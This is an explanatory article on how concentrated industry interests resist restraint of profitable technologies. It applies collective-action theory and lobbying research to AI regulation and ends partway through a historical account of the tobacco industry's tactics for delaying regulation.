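# Concentrated industry beneficiaries and the politics of restraining profitable technologies, from tobacco to AI

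## Why a few large winners can outweigh many small losers

Governments have restrained several profitable technologies after their harm became clear. Restraint here means any deliberate limit on making or using a technology, such as a ban, phase-out, cap, licence or pause. Governments have taxed cigarettes and limited where people can smoke, taken lead out of gasoline, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and begun, unevenly, to limit the burning of fossil fuels. In each case, companies that made the product resisted, sometimes for decades.

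Social scientists explain much of the resistance to restraining profitable products by how the gains and losses are distributed. An interest is concentrated when each member of a small group stands to gain or lose a lot from a policy, and diffuse when each member of a large group stands to gain or lose a little. Restraining a profitable product usually causes heavy losses for a few manufacturers, while the gains, mostly better health or a safer environment, are spread thinly over the population. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because only a few companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable models, and they would bear much of the direct cost of a cap or a pause.

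Giberson, in *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, tentatively traced the observation that a few large winners can outweigh many small losers to E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who studied how the US Congress wrote the Smoot-Hawley tariff in 1929 and 1930. Schattschneider judged the interests for and against the tariff to be roughly equal in theory, yet nearly all the pressure on Congress came from those in favor. He concluded that "equal stakes do not produce equal pressures". Thirty years later, the economist Mancur Olson explained why.

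### Olson's theory of groups

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what many earlier social scientists had assumed. A lobby wins collective goods, meaning benefits that no member can keep the others from enjoying. The defeat of a regulation, for example, helps every firm in the industry, including those that paid nothing towards defeating it. Each firm therefore does best if the others pay and it enjoys the benefit for free, which economists call free riding.

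Whether anyone pays at all depends on a comparison that takes a little algebra. Let C be the total cost of obtaining the good, V its value to the whole group, and Vᵢ its value to one member, i. That member's share of the group's gain is Fᵢ = Vᵢ/V. If member i pays the entire bill, its net gain is Vᵢ − C, so it comes out ahead by acting alone whenever

Vᵢ > C, or equivalently Fᵢ > C/V.

A member will thus pay for joint action alone if its share of the group's gain exceeds the full cost. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged" and presumed that it would get what it wanted, possibly without organizing at all. In a somewhat larger group, which he called "intermediate", there may be no member willing to pay alone, but members can still notice who is shirking. Such a group may succeed if its members reach an agreement. In a "latent" group, such as taxpayers or consumers,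 one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone else, so nobody has a reason to contribute or to react when others do not. Larger groups also face higher costs for finding members, bargaining with them and running an office.

Latent groups sometimes organize, but they need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each individual contributed. Some unions, for example, can make membership a condition of employment. Olson's most instructive case is the American Farm Bureau Federation, which grew out of local associations that many states required before they would fund a county agent, a public adviser on farming methods. Farmers who joined got technical publications by mail and first call on the agent's time. Membership reached 466,000 in 1921. After critics objected that public money was subsidizing a lobby, a new agreement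 limited what agents could do for members alone. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the Bureau had helped pass laws that farmers liked during those years. Olson blamed the loss of the private benefit, but the slump in farm incomes over the same period is another plausible cause, and he did not separate the two.

Businesses seldom need such devices, because most industries contain few firms. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers are at the other extreme. Olson (2008) pointed out in *collective action*, his entry for an economics dictionary, that no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for them.

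Olson also described a limit on business power that later users of his theory tend to forget. An industry is a small group, but business as a whole is a latent one. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics in the mid-twentieth century and still failed to stop measures it opposed. Olson concluded that an industry is strongest on matters that concern it alone, where it is normally the only organized force, and weaker on questions that divide the whole nation, where it faces other large organizations.

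### A worked example with equal stakes

Suppose a government proposes a rule that would cost five equal firms $10 billion in total and give 100 million people $100 each, also $10 billion in total. The firms can run a $50 million campaign that raises the chance of defeating the rule by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million, to the industry. Each firm's 20% share is $100 million in expectation, twice the cost of the campaign, so any one of them would pay for all of it. In Olson's symbols, Fᵢ (0.2) exceeds C/V (0.1), so the five firms form a privileged group.

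Each citizen's expected loss is $5, and the public's is $500 million. A counter-campaign that won back the 5 points at the same price would cost fifty cents per citizen and return ten times that. But someone who gives fifty cents funds only one hundred-millionth of the campaign. If every dollar is equally effective, the gift raises the rule's chances by five in ten billion, which is worth about five millionths of a cent to the giver.

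A larger stake per person barely helps. If the rule were worth $10,000 to each citizen, the public's total stake would be $1 trillion, a hundred times the industry's, but the return on the same fifty cents would still be a tiny fraction of a cent. The public is held back more by how little influence each person has than by how little each person loses. The prospect of very large harm from a technology therefore does not by itself produce a well-funded movement against it.

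With ten equal firms instead of five, each would gain $50 million, exactly the cost of lobbying. With eleven, no firm would pay alone, so two or more would have to agree to share the cost. An industry with one large firm and hundreds of tiny ones would remain privileged as long as the large firm held more than a tenth of the stake. In the original five-firm example, one firm pays and the other four collect $400 million between them for nothing, which Olson described as a tendency for the great to be victims of "exploitation" by the small. Because the paying firm counts only its own fifth of the gain, it stops spending when one more dollar brings the industry less than five. Even a concentrated industry will therefore usually lobby less than its common interest would justify, unless its members share the cost in proportion to their gains.

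The 5-point shift is an assumption. Olson's theory doesn't predict how much a campaign changes the odds, so that has to be estimated from evidence. If the campaign moved the odds by only 1 point, each firm would gain $20 million, too little for any of them to pay for it alone, though the industry as a whole would still profit. Below half a point, the industry as a whole would lose money on the campaign.

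Citizens can also vote, which the example leaves out. Olson noted that voting takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort, and he quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would not give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart kings but would vote for them by twenty to one. People who will never fund a counter-campaign may still punish a politician at the polls if they notice what he did.

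### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker on what industries get

Olson's theory explains who organizes, and three Chicago school economists studied what organized groups obtain from government. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, above all keep out competitors. An industry with political influence will commonly prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His work is a main source of the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

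In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, a politician wants support from both the industry and voters. Voters with a small stake won't spend time learning about an issue, which favors the industry, but voters who lose enough eventually react, so the politician stops short of giving the industry everything it asks for. Gary Becker's 1983 model of competing pressure groups adds the effect of waste. When a favor takes much more from the losers than it gives the winners, the losers have more reason to push back for each dollar the winners keep. By this logic, an industry should find it harder to protect a product whose harm far exceeds its profits, although harm that nobody can see or trace creates little pressure.

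Theories of this kind overlook that legislators, presidents and officials have aims of their own and can resist outside pressure. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a Princeton teaching text on political analysis, compares the government in such accounts to a sailboat that goes wherever wind and tide push it.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that capture was one outcome among several. In the 1970s he developed a scheme, described in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), that sorts policies by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or widely spread. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 book Wilson edited on US regulatory agencies, includes the names he later gave to the four resulting kinds of politics.

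| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics: unions and employers fight over what counts as an unfair labor practice | Entrepreneurial politics: US car safety laws of the 1960s |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics: a tax loophole for one industry | Majoritarian politics: social security |

In interest group politics, two organized sides bargain and neither wins permanently, and the side that loses one round goes to court or reopens the deal. Capture occurs mainly in client politics, where the beneficiaries want to restrict competition and avoid publicity that might lead the people who lose out to organize. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organize, and opinion about the proper role of government matters more than lobbying.

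Restraining a harmful product normally falls under entrepreneurial politics, where Wilson's and Olson's predictions differ. Under Olson's theory, the public has almost no chance against five firms like those in the example. Wilson pointed out that Congress had passed car safety laws and other consumer measures over the objections of well-organized businesses. He explained that legislators have much to win and little to lose by drawing attention to such an issue. They present it as an evil, if possible with a company or a victim to personify it, and they resist compromise because it would spoil the moral appeal. The politician's reward, in votes or reputation, is private, so it works much like a selective incentive in Olson's theory and allows one ambitious person to act for millions who will not contribute. The two accounts are compatible if Olson's describes ordinary times and Wilson's describes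 the occasions when someone manages to raise an issue's salience, the weight the public gives it compared with other issues.

The typology is less firm than it looks in the table, and three difficulties bear directly on AI. Gustavsson asked from what baseline one should measure costs and benefits. Compared with no income tax, a high Swedish tax rate on one income bracket takes from a few and gives to many. But once the tax exists, politicians argue over whether to cut the rate from 65% to 60%, which would benefit a few at the expense of the many. Tax loopholes show the same problem. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* treats creating them as client politics, whereas *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford lecture slide, uses closing them as its example of entrepreneurial politics.

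The teaching text also objects that politics shapes who bears the costs, so one cannot treat their distribution as a fixed cause. It replaces Wilson's question with the question of which side is effectively organized. Peter Schuck, whose review of Wilson's book DeLong cited, raised the simplest objection, that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits.

### The blocking argument

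Put together, these theories yield a case for expecting that AI's concentrated beneficiaries will stop restraint. This blocking argument, to give it a name, has six premises:

1. The gains from AI go to a few firms and their investors.
2. Such groups organize more readily than the public does.
3. Organized money usually stops restrictions or weakens them.
4. The industry stays united against restraint.
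5. Governments side with the industry because they depend on its money.
6. Neither organized workers nor a disaster outweighs all this.

Olson's theory supports the second premise well and the others hardly at all. The first is a factual claim about markets, and a weaker version of it would be enough for the argument. Suppose the worked example also included 100 million users who would each lose $1,000 under the rule. The users would lose $100 billion in total, so the firms would bear only about 9% of the rule's cost. But each firm would have the same sum at stake and would still pay for the whole campaign by itself. A lab with billions of dollars at risk has reason to fight restraint even if most of the value of AI goes to other people. Spreading the gains widely changes how many other parties are in the dispute and what kind they are.

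The third premise is that spending produces results, which the example covered with the assumed 5 points. The fourth is that a given restraint hurts all the firms in roughly the same way. Stigler's work gives a reason to doubt the fourth, because an established lab may benefit from a licence that newcomers cannot afford, and a firm that sells a safer substitute may want the rule outright. The industry then no longer shares one collective good, and some firms spend money opposing the others.

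The fifth premise goes beyond Olson by giving the government its own interests to protect, in tax revenue, investment or national standing. The other premises leave open the possibility that officials are neutral, in which case an industry would have to keep persuading them, and a determined politician of the kind Wilson describes could change their minds. The sixth premise is that the public lacks its two likeliest sources of strength, unions and a disaster. Unions are large groups that do have selective incentives, so they can match an industry in organization. A disaster makes voters pay attention to a question they had ignored.

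The premises are generalizations, so the conclusion is likely, not certain. The premises also don't carry equal weight. If organized money seldom changed policy, the industry's unity would hardly matter. If the industry split evenly on a question, it could lose its advantage over the public on that question, even though every lab remained rich and well organized.

### When restraint of AI changes cell

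In the blocking argument, AI restraint is a contest between a few labs and a diffuse public, which puts it in the entrepreneurial cell of Wilson's table. A duty to test the most capable models before release fits that cell, because it would fall on a handful of developers, at least at first. But a licence that shuts out new competitors benefits the firms that hold it and spreads its cost over their customers, as in client politics. Limits on using AI in one profession could set organized practitioners against organized vendors, as in interest group politics.

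A long pause or a tight cap on computing power would impose costs far beyond the labs. Users would lose consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and businesses that had planned around better models would lose too. Because both the costs and the safety benefits would be widespread, the question would move towards majoritarian politics, where parties and public opinion count for more. It would move only part of the way, because the labs would keep their large stakes and their organization. The version of the table that sorts by organization would leave the policy in the same place, with organized opponents and unorganized supporters, so Wilson's version and the teaching text's classify the same policy differently.

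Much then depends on whether users defend the technology, and they may not. Like the citizen in the worked example, someone who would lose $1,000 of value from a restriction has no reason to fund a campaign that will succeed or fail regardless of their contribution. The labs would go on paying for the defense by themselves, and a politician who looked only at the organized opposition would see the same few firms as before.

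Users may also resent losing what they have, and they can easily express that resentment by voting. A user whose tool disappears knows it the same day and knows which law was responsible, whereas no one can point to a harm that a restriction prevented. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that elected politicians may respond to an unorganized public if they expect it to become angry and hold them responsible. In that case, millions of users could protect the industry without giving it money.

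Gustavsson's point about baselines suggests when each outcome is more likely. Limiting a model that nobody has used yet doesn't disrupt anyone's daily life, and at first costs only one company its potential profit. Once people have built their work around the model, the same limit takes away something they rely on. Early limits should therefore meet less public resistance than late ones, though politicians will also have less evidence to justify them because most of the harm has yet to appear. Deploying a model quickly and widely would help a lab politically as well as commercially.

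Schuck's objection applies especially to AI, because the diffuse gains from the technology and from restraining it go largely to the same people. A programmer may rely on a coding model every day and also fear that its successor will take their job. Many people in this position do not yet know which gain is larger.

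## How often concentrated industries win, and how much lobbying achieves

The worked example assumed that a $50 million campaign cut a rule's chances by 5 percentage points, and the firms' decision to pay depended on that assumption. The third premise of the blocking argument, that organized money usually stops or weakens restrictions, depends on how large the shift is in practice. The shift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the lobbying. Two economists have estimated it for one large climate bill. A team of political scientists followed nearly a hundred disputes, recorded who won, and found much less evidence that money decides the outcome.

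### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey, would have set a falling cap on US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. Emissions were to fall 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% by 2050. The House passed the bill in June 2009, but the Senate dropped its own version thirteen months later. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against Waxman-Markey, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reported that the bill drew about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time, and more than any other policy between 2000 and 2016.

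In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Meng and Rode tried to work out what the lobbying money achieved. They first estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose, using market prices rather than the companies' own claims. While Congress debated cap and trade, people could trade a prediction-market contract that paid out only if it became law. If a contract that would pay $1 sold for 45 cents, traders as a group put the chance of a law at about 45%.

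Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, had already shown how to combine these odds with stock prices. In a simplified form, which ignores the possibility of some other climate law, a firm's market value V on a given day is

V = V₀(1 + γq),

where V₀ is the firm's value with no climate law, q is the probability that the bill passes, and γ is the proportion by which the law would change the firm's value. When q moves by Δq, the stock should move by about γ × Δq, beyond whatever the rest of the market does. Suppose the odds rise from 40% to 50% and an oil company's shares fall half a percent more than the market's movement would explain. Then γ is −0.005/0.10, or −5%, so investors expect the law to cost a $20 billion company about $1 billion. The method works for a law that never took effect, because the odds went up and down while the bill was alive. Meng estimated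 that Waxman-Markey would have cut the total value of listed US firms by $150 billion, or roughly 1%.

The price of a contract equals the average trader's belief only under particular assumptions about how traders treat risk, and only if richer traders don't hold systematically different beliefs. The error is usually small while the price stays between 20 and 80 cents. A bigger worry is that few people traded this contract, so a single large bettor could have moved its price. Meng therefore relied on busy trading days with major political news, such as the day in April 2010 when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support. He also found that firms in industries that qualified for free permits did better than firms in industries that fell short of the threshold, which suggests that investors understood the bill. He could not confirm that they expected exactly the law in the bill.

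Meng and Rode then matched each firm's expected gain or loss with its lobbying reports from mid-2009 to the end of 2010. Firms with more at stake spent more, on both sides, as Olson's theory predicts. The big spenders included General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which stood to gain, and Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, which stood to lose. The gainers as a group outspent the losers.

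Meng and Rode estimated the influence of lobbying with a game-theory model of a contest in which firms spend money to shift the odds in their own favor. They concluded that lobbying by firms that stood to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by firms that stood to gain. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, emLab, adds that returns diminished on both sides. They calculated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying, and that lobbying reduced this to 42%. An earlier estimate put the worldwide cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion in climate damage. Multiplying that by the 13-percentage-point drop gives their headline figure, an expected social cost of about $60 billion.

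The 13-point estimate depends on a dollar of lobbying having had more effect for losers than for gainers. If the effects had been equal, the gainers' larger spending would, if anything, have helped the bill. Meng's 2014 paper on the same bill found that an extra dollar of lobbying brought gainers and losers the same return, as Becker's model of pressure groups implies. The 2019 result is newer and was published in a journal, but it deserves some caution because the finding changed between two analyses of one bill. The pair told Gabbatiss that losers may organize more easily, know more about the policy's consequences or lobby on related issues, but that they lacked the data to tell which explanation was right. Senate procedure may be part of the reason, since supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster and opponents needed only 41 to sustain one.

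As a rough estimate, shareholders avoided nearly $20 billion in expected losses (13% of Meng's $150 billion), almost thirty times the $700 million that the two sides spent together. Individual firms earned a lower return. It averaged over 400% in Rode's summary of an earlier version of the study, which put the effect at up to 12 points. The two calculations use different models and aren't exactly comparable, but free riding would make individual returns lower than the collective one.

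Under cap and trade, the government gives out some permits for free. Meng and Rode also calculated that giving more of them to the firms lobbying hardest against the bill would have raised its chances of passing. *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019) quotes Meng as saying that "subtle design changes" can reduce opposition. Such compensation could be unpopular, as Meng and Rode conceded, since it rewards firms for opposing the bill.

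### Campaign contributions and votes

High returns on political spending raise a question that the economist Gordon Tullock asked in the early 1970s: if government decisions are worth so much to companies, why is there so little money in politics? *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that campaign contributions are mostly not an attempt to buy policy. Individuals give most of the money, and they give more as their incomes rise, much as they would spend more on any pastime. As of 2003, contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of the US economy in over a century.

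Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed earlier studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote, and only one in four found that they do. Such studies have trouble separating the effect of a donation from the reasons it was given. A senator from a coal state receives money from coal companies and votes for coal, but would probably vote that way without the money, because many voters there work in mines. When Ansolabehere and his co-authors controlled for unobserved differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little remaining relationship between money and votes.

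That does not contradict Meng and Rode, who studied lobbying, a much larger expense than campaign contributions. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) estimated that interest groups spent about $2 billion a year lobbying the US federal government and gave about $500 million in campaign contributions per two-year election cycle, an eighth as much per year. Most of the lobbying money pays the salaries of people who write reports and meet officials. Diminishing returns also explain part of Tullock's puzzle. The first meeting with a committee's staff may be worth many times its cost and the fiftieth worth nothing, so a company can earn a high average return and still have no reason to spend more.

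Some research does link contributions to votes. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites Gao and Huang, who found that members of Congress with large contributions from carbon-emitting firms are more likely to cast climate-skeptic votes. Again, it is unclear whether the money changed the votes or followed them. Ansolabehere's evidence predates super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, so it cannot establish the effects of spending on that scale.

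### Ninety-eight lobbying disputes

One bill may not be typical. Baumgartner and colleagues thought that writers on lobbying relied too heavily on dramatic cases, so they drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active lobbies a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the most recent issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing facilities. From more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002, they identified 214 "sides", each a set of people who wanted the same outcome, and then tracked what happened for four years.

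According to the book's synopsis, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, reported that the side with more lobbyists, larger budgets and more political donations won only half the time.

A campaign could fail even without organized opposition. Telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal a 3% phone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer groups, supported them, and nobody organized against them. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next session the budget surplus was gone, so legislators no longer wanted to give up $5 billion a year.

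Several members of the team later used the same data to compare types of advocates. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010), in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, estimated the chance that a side would get at least part of what it wanted after four years, with its other characteristics held at typical values:

| Who made up the side | Defending existing policy | Seeking a change |
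|---|---|---|
| Mainly business | 86% | 52% |
| Mainly citizen groups | 84% | 49% |
| A mix of business and citizen groups | 58% | 21% |

Sides seeking a change were about 37 percentage points less likely to win than sides defending existing policy. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to the opposition raised a side's chances by 9 points. Business did no better than citizen groups after controlling for which side each was on. These estimates are based on only 122 sides, so small differences in the table mean little.

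Defenders have an advantage partly because of how the team counted success. A side defending existing policy succeeds whenever nothing changes, and little changed on most of the 98 issues. Some defenders won because Congress never took up their issue. Hojnacki and colleagues also tested whether opposition from business lowered another side's chances, and found no significant effect. They concluded that business has an edge in getting things done but no special power to block others. This is a problem for the third premise, because concentrated interests are better at stopping a law than at passing one, but so are environmental groups and everyone else.

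These findings don't show that wealth brings little power, because existing policy is the result of earlier contests, which rich groups may have won. An industry whose product is legal and lightly regulated already has most of what it wants, and a study of who obtains policy changes won't count its earlier success. Money on one side also tends to attract money on the other, which hides the effect of both. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledged that they probably undercounted small regulatory matters, since the lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies often don't have to register as lobbyists.

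Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the opposite conclusion with a different method. They recorded where 30 leading interest groups and ten industries stood on some 2,000 opinion-poll questions and found that these groups did have influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this result with Baumgartner's. Gilens and Page picked the 30 groups by reputation, however, and a group gets a reputation for power partly by winning. Baumgartner's sample began with whatever issues lobbyists were working on, so it includes many more failed efforts.

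### Coalitions that help diffuse interests

Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that consumers and other diffuse groups win quite often, whereas Olson expected large groups to lose because they cannot organize. Trumbull thought organizing was less of a difficulty for them than gaining legitimacy, which means convincing legislators that their aims serve the public better than the industry's do. They gain it through what he called "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists join with regulators or some of the companies and justify their demands by a wider benefit, such as protection from harm or broader access to goods. He used cases from retailing, credit, pharmaceuticals and farming in several countries to explain why industry had less influence than people assume over European farm policy and US drug policy.

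A reviewer in *Political Science Quarterly* agreed that diffuse interests win more often than a naive Chicago-style model implies, but thought Trumbull had misread Olson, whose theory he was attacking. Olson never claimed that large groups do not form, and the reviewer recalled him asking many times why so many exist. The reviewer thought ideology and social ties, as well as selective incentives, could hold such groups together. The reviewer considered it a more damaging mistake to merge Olson's theory with the separate Chicago theory of regulatory capture. Olson had described a problem that suitable institutions can solve, and a consumer movement that manages to organize is an example of the solution.

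The reviewer's objection is about Olson, and leaves open whether coalitions of the kind Trumbull describes work. One of Baumgartner's cases suggests that they can. US banks have tried for decades to limit who may join credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members. The banks had contacts in every congressional district, many lobbyists and a large fund for donations. The credit unions had a small-town image and a federal regulator whose main job was to keep them viable. The banks kept losing in Congress and before the regulator. They won only in court, and those rulings sent the issue back to Congress. The banks also appealed to newspaper editors, but, as one of their lobbyists recalled, "no one wants to tax mom and pop." The credit unions were also an organized industry, however, so they did not have to overcome the free riding that consumers face.

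The statistics support Trumbull's account of alliances with government better than his account of alliances between business and citizen groups. In the table, sides that mixed business with citizen groups did worst, whether they defended existing policy or challenged it. Hojnacki and her co-authors suspected that such alliances form on matters that are a low priority for some members, but could not test this. Government support looks more useful. A business side that defended existing policy had an 86% chance of success, which fell to 53% if the president's administration opposed it. For a business side seeking change, the administration's opposition reduced the chance from 52% to 16%. On these numbers, an activist who can recruit only one ally would do better with the administration than with a sympathetic company.

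### Quiet and noisy politics

Business may also do well because voters aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters seldom follow the rules, so political parties mostly leave the subject alone. Managers then get the rules they want because they are well equipped to lobby and legislators defer to their expertise. Culpepper thought that lobbying and deference mattered more than donations, which fits what Ansolabehere and colleagues found about votes. He called this "quiet politics" and contrasted it with "noisy" politics on subjects such as executive pay, where voters are paying attention and politicians know it.

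A decade later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, wrote that groups with fewer economic resources could win on issues where they attracted public concern, usually through the media. In Switzerland, united business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. After the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interest and began looking after themselves individually once they saw that the government would impose structural reforms on them. But business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Swiss associations defeated an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, a claim that the press took up. Voters can also follow only a few issues at a time, so most regulation gets little public attention.

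Hojnacki and colleagues, however, found that an issue's salience made no significant difference to whether a side succeeded. Their test was not well suited to Culpepper's claim, because it assumed that salience affected every side in the same way. If public attention helped citizen groups and hurt their business opponents, the two effects would tend to cancel out. They also cite a more relevant finding by the political scientist Mark Smith, that public attention limits the influence of business as a whole because the issues that unite businesses tend to attract organized citizens. Olson had noticed the same weakness in the National Association of Manufacturers. The effect of public attention seems limited, though, since lobbying apparently hurt Waxman-Markey even though it was among the most prominent bills in Congress.

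Voters' attention also has to last after a law passes, because agencies then write the detailed rules, courts hear challenges and committees reconsider the budget. Business can afford to take part in every stage, and Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues observed in an article for the website Good Authority that it does well when its opponents "can't fight every battle". A restriction can therefore lose much of its force in proceedings that few voters follow.

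The third premise of the blocking argument therefore needs to be narrower. A shift of the size Meng and Rode estimated could defeat a bill with even odds of passing, but a bill that started with a 90% chance would probably still pass. An industry's lobbying is most effective when the law it dislikes does not yet exist, the outcome is close and the public is not paying much attention. In a country that sets no limit on training large AI models, the frontier labs have the first of these advantages, because they get their way if nothing happens. They lose it once a limit becomes law and they have to seek its repeal. They also lose it if they seek preemption, a national law barring states or provinces from making their own AI rules, because they then have to get a law passed.

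## How an industry delays restriction, and how courts got round it: tobacco

American cigarette makers held off serious regulation for more than thirty years after the US government formally concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. They were few and well organized, and because their product was already legal, they got their way whenever Congress did nothing. Historians can follow their methods in unusual detail because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to hand over internal files. The same lawsuits led to restrictions that Congress had not imposed.

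### Funding doubt

Two American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest tobacco companies then worked with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because research money would let them amplify scientists who doubted the link.

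On January 4, 1954, the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. *TIRC Announced*, an archived document that reproduces the text, lists manufacturers, growers' associations and warehouse associations among the sponsors. The sponsors conceded that reputable doctors had carried out the mouse experiments then in the news. But they said that lung cancer might have many causes, that authorities disagreed, and that there was "no proof" that cigarettes were a cause. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

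The money went through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It paid for genuine research, but little of that research could settle the question. The first chairman of its scientific board, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. The committee also sponsored no epidemiological studies, which compare disease rates in different groups of people. In a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

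Other scientists were doing the relevant studies. In 1954, Hammond and Horn reported on 187,766 men whose smoking histories volunteers had collected for the American Cancer Society. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*, regular cigarette smokers had a death rate 63% higher than men who had never smoked.

The companies' scientists had fewer doubts than their employers expressed in public. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that they tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who toured North American laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people he met believed that smoking caused the disease. Yet a vice president of Philip Morris promised in 1972 that "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it". The company acknowledged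 the medical consensus on its website only in 1999. A few months later, its representatives wrote to the US securities regulator that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, described the research program as a way of creating a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial connection to the industry. The companies did not have to win the controversy, because a legislator who believes that scientists disagree has a respectable reason to wait, and waiting left cigarettes unregulated. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) argues that sugar producers invented much of this method and that tobacco companies adopted it in the 1950s.

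In 1958 the manufacturers founded a separate lobby, the Tobacco Institute, to publicize the industry's case and influence Congress. Each company paid in proportion to its sales, which dealt with the free riding that Olson expected even in a small group. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) reproduces an account of the Institute's work at a time when Congress had more than 13 bills before it to restrict cigarette sales and advertising. The Institute paid newspapers to reprint a lead article from the business magazine *Barron's*.

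The companies adapted the approach as the dispute moved to second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) described how Philip Morris, with help from Congressman Thomas Bliley, delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of the risks by two and a half years, until December 1992. The company called its strategy "sand in the gears". In 1994, R.J. Reynolds created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back to fight federal regulation. Apollonio and Bero found in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (2007) that the company drew public and legislative support for the coalition by keeping its own role secret.

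Companies also offered to regulate themselves. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, that shows the industry knew voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels did not work. The industry promoted these agreements to head off binding rules and keep its access to ministers. Researchers later found that British children still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry agreed to restrict it.

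Nobody can measure how much of the delay these campaigns caused. Many adults smoked, nicotine made it hard for them to stop, and governments had their own reasons to go slowly. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how tobacco firms persuaded West Germany's post-war government that a domestic cigarette industry mattered to trade and the economy, even though some people were already worried about health in the early 1950s. Sowing doubt probably worked best where politicians already preferred not to act.

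### Weak laws that displaced stronger ones

In 1964, after a Surgeon General's report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission moved to require packs and advertisements to state that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress passed a milder law in 1965 that required packs to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and stopped the Commission and the states from requiring any warning in advertisements for the next few years. A second law, signed in 1970, banned cigarette commercials on radio and television but also barred the states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

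An industry normally prefers no law. But when an agency or state is about to act, the industry does better with a weak national law that preempts the stronger rule than with no national law. It can then claim that the government has already dealt with the problem, and anyone who wants a stronger rule has to change national law, which is much harder than persuading one agency.

The companies used the same approach against local limits on smoking in restaurants and workplaces. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) notes that states have often adopted a measure only after many of their communities had tried it. A state law that sets a modest standard and forbids stricter local rules stops that process at the start. It also moves the decision from hundreds of councils, which an industry would struggle to lobby one by one, to a single legislature.

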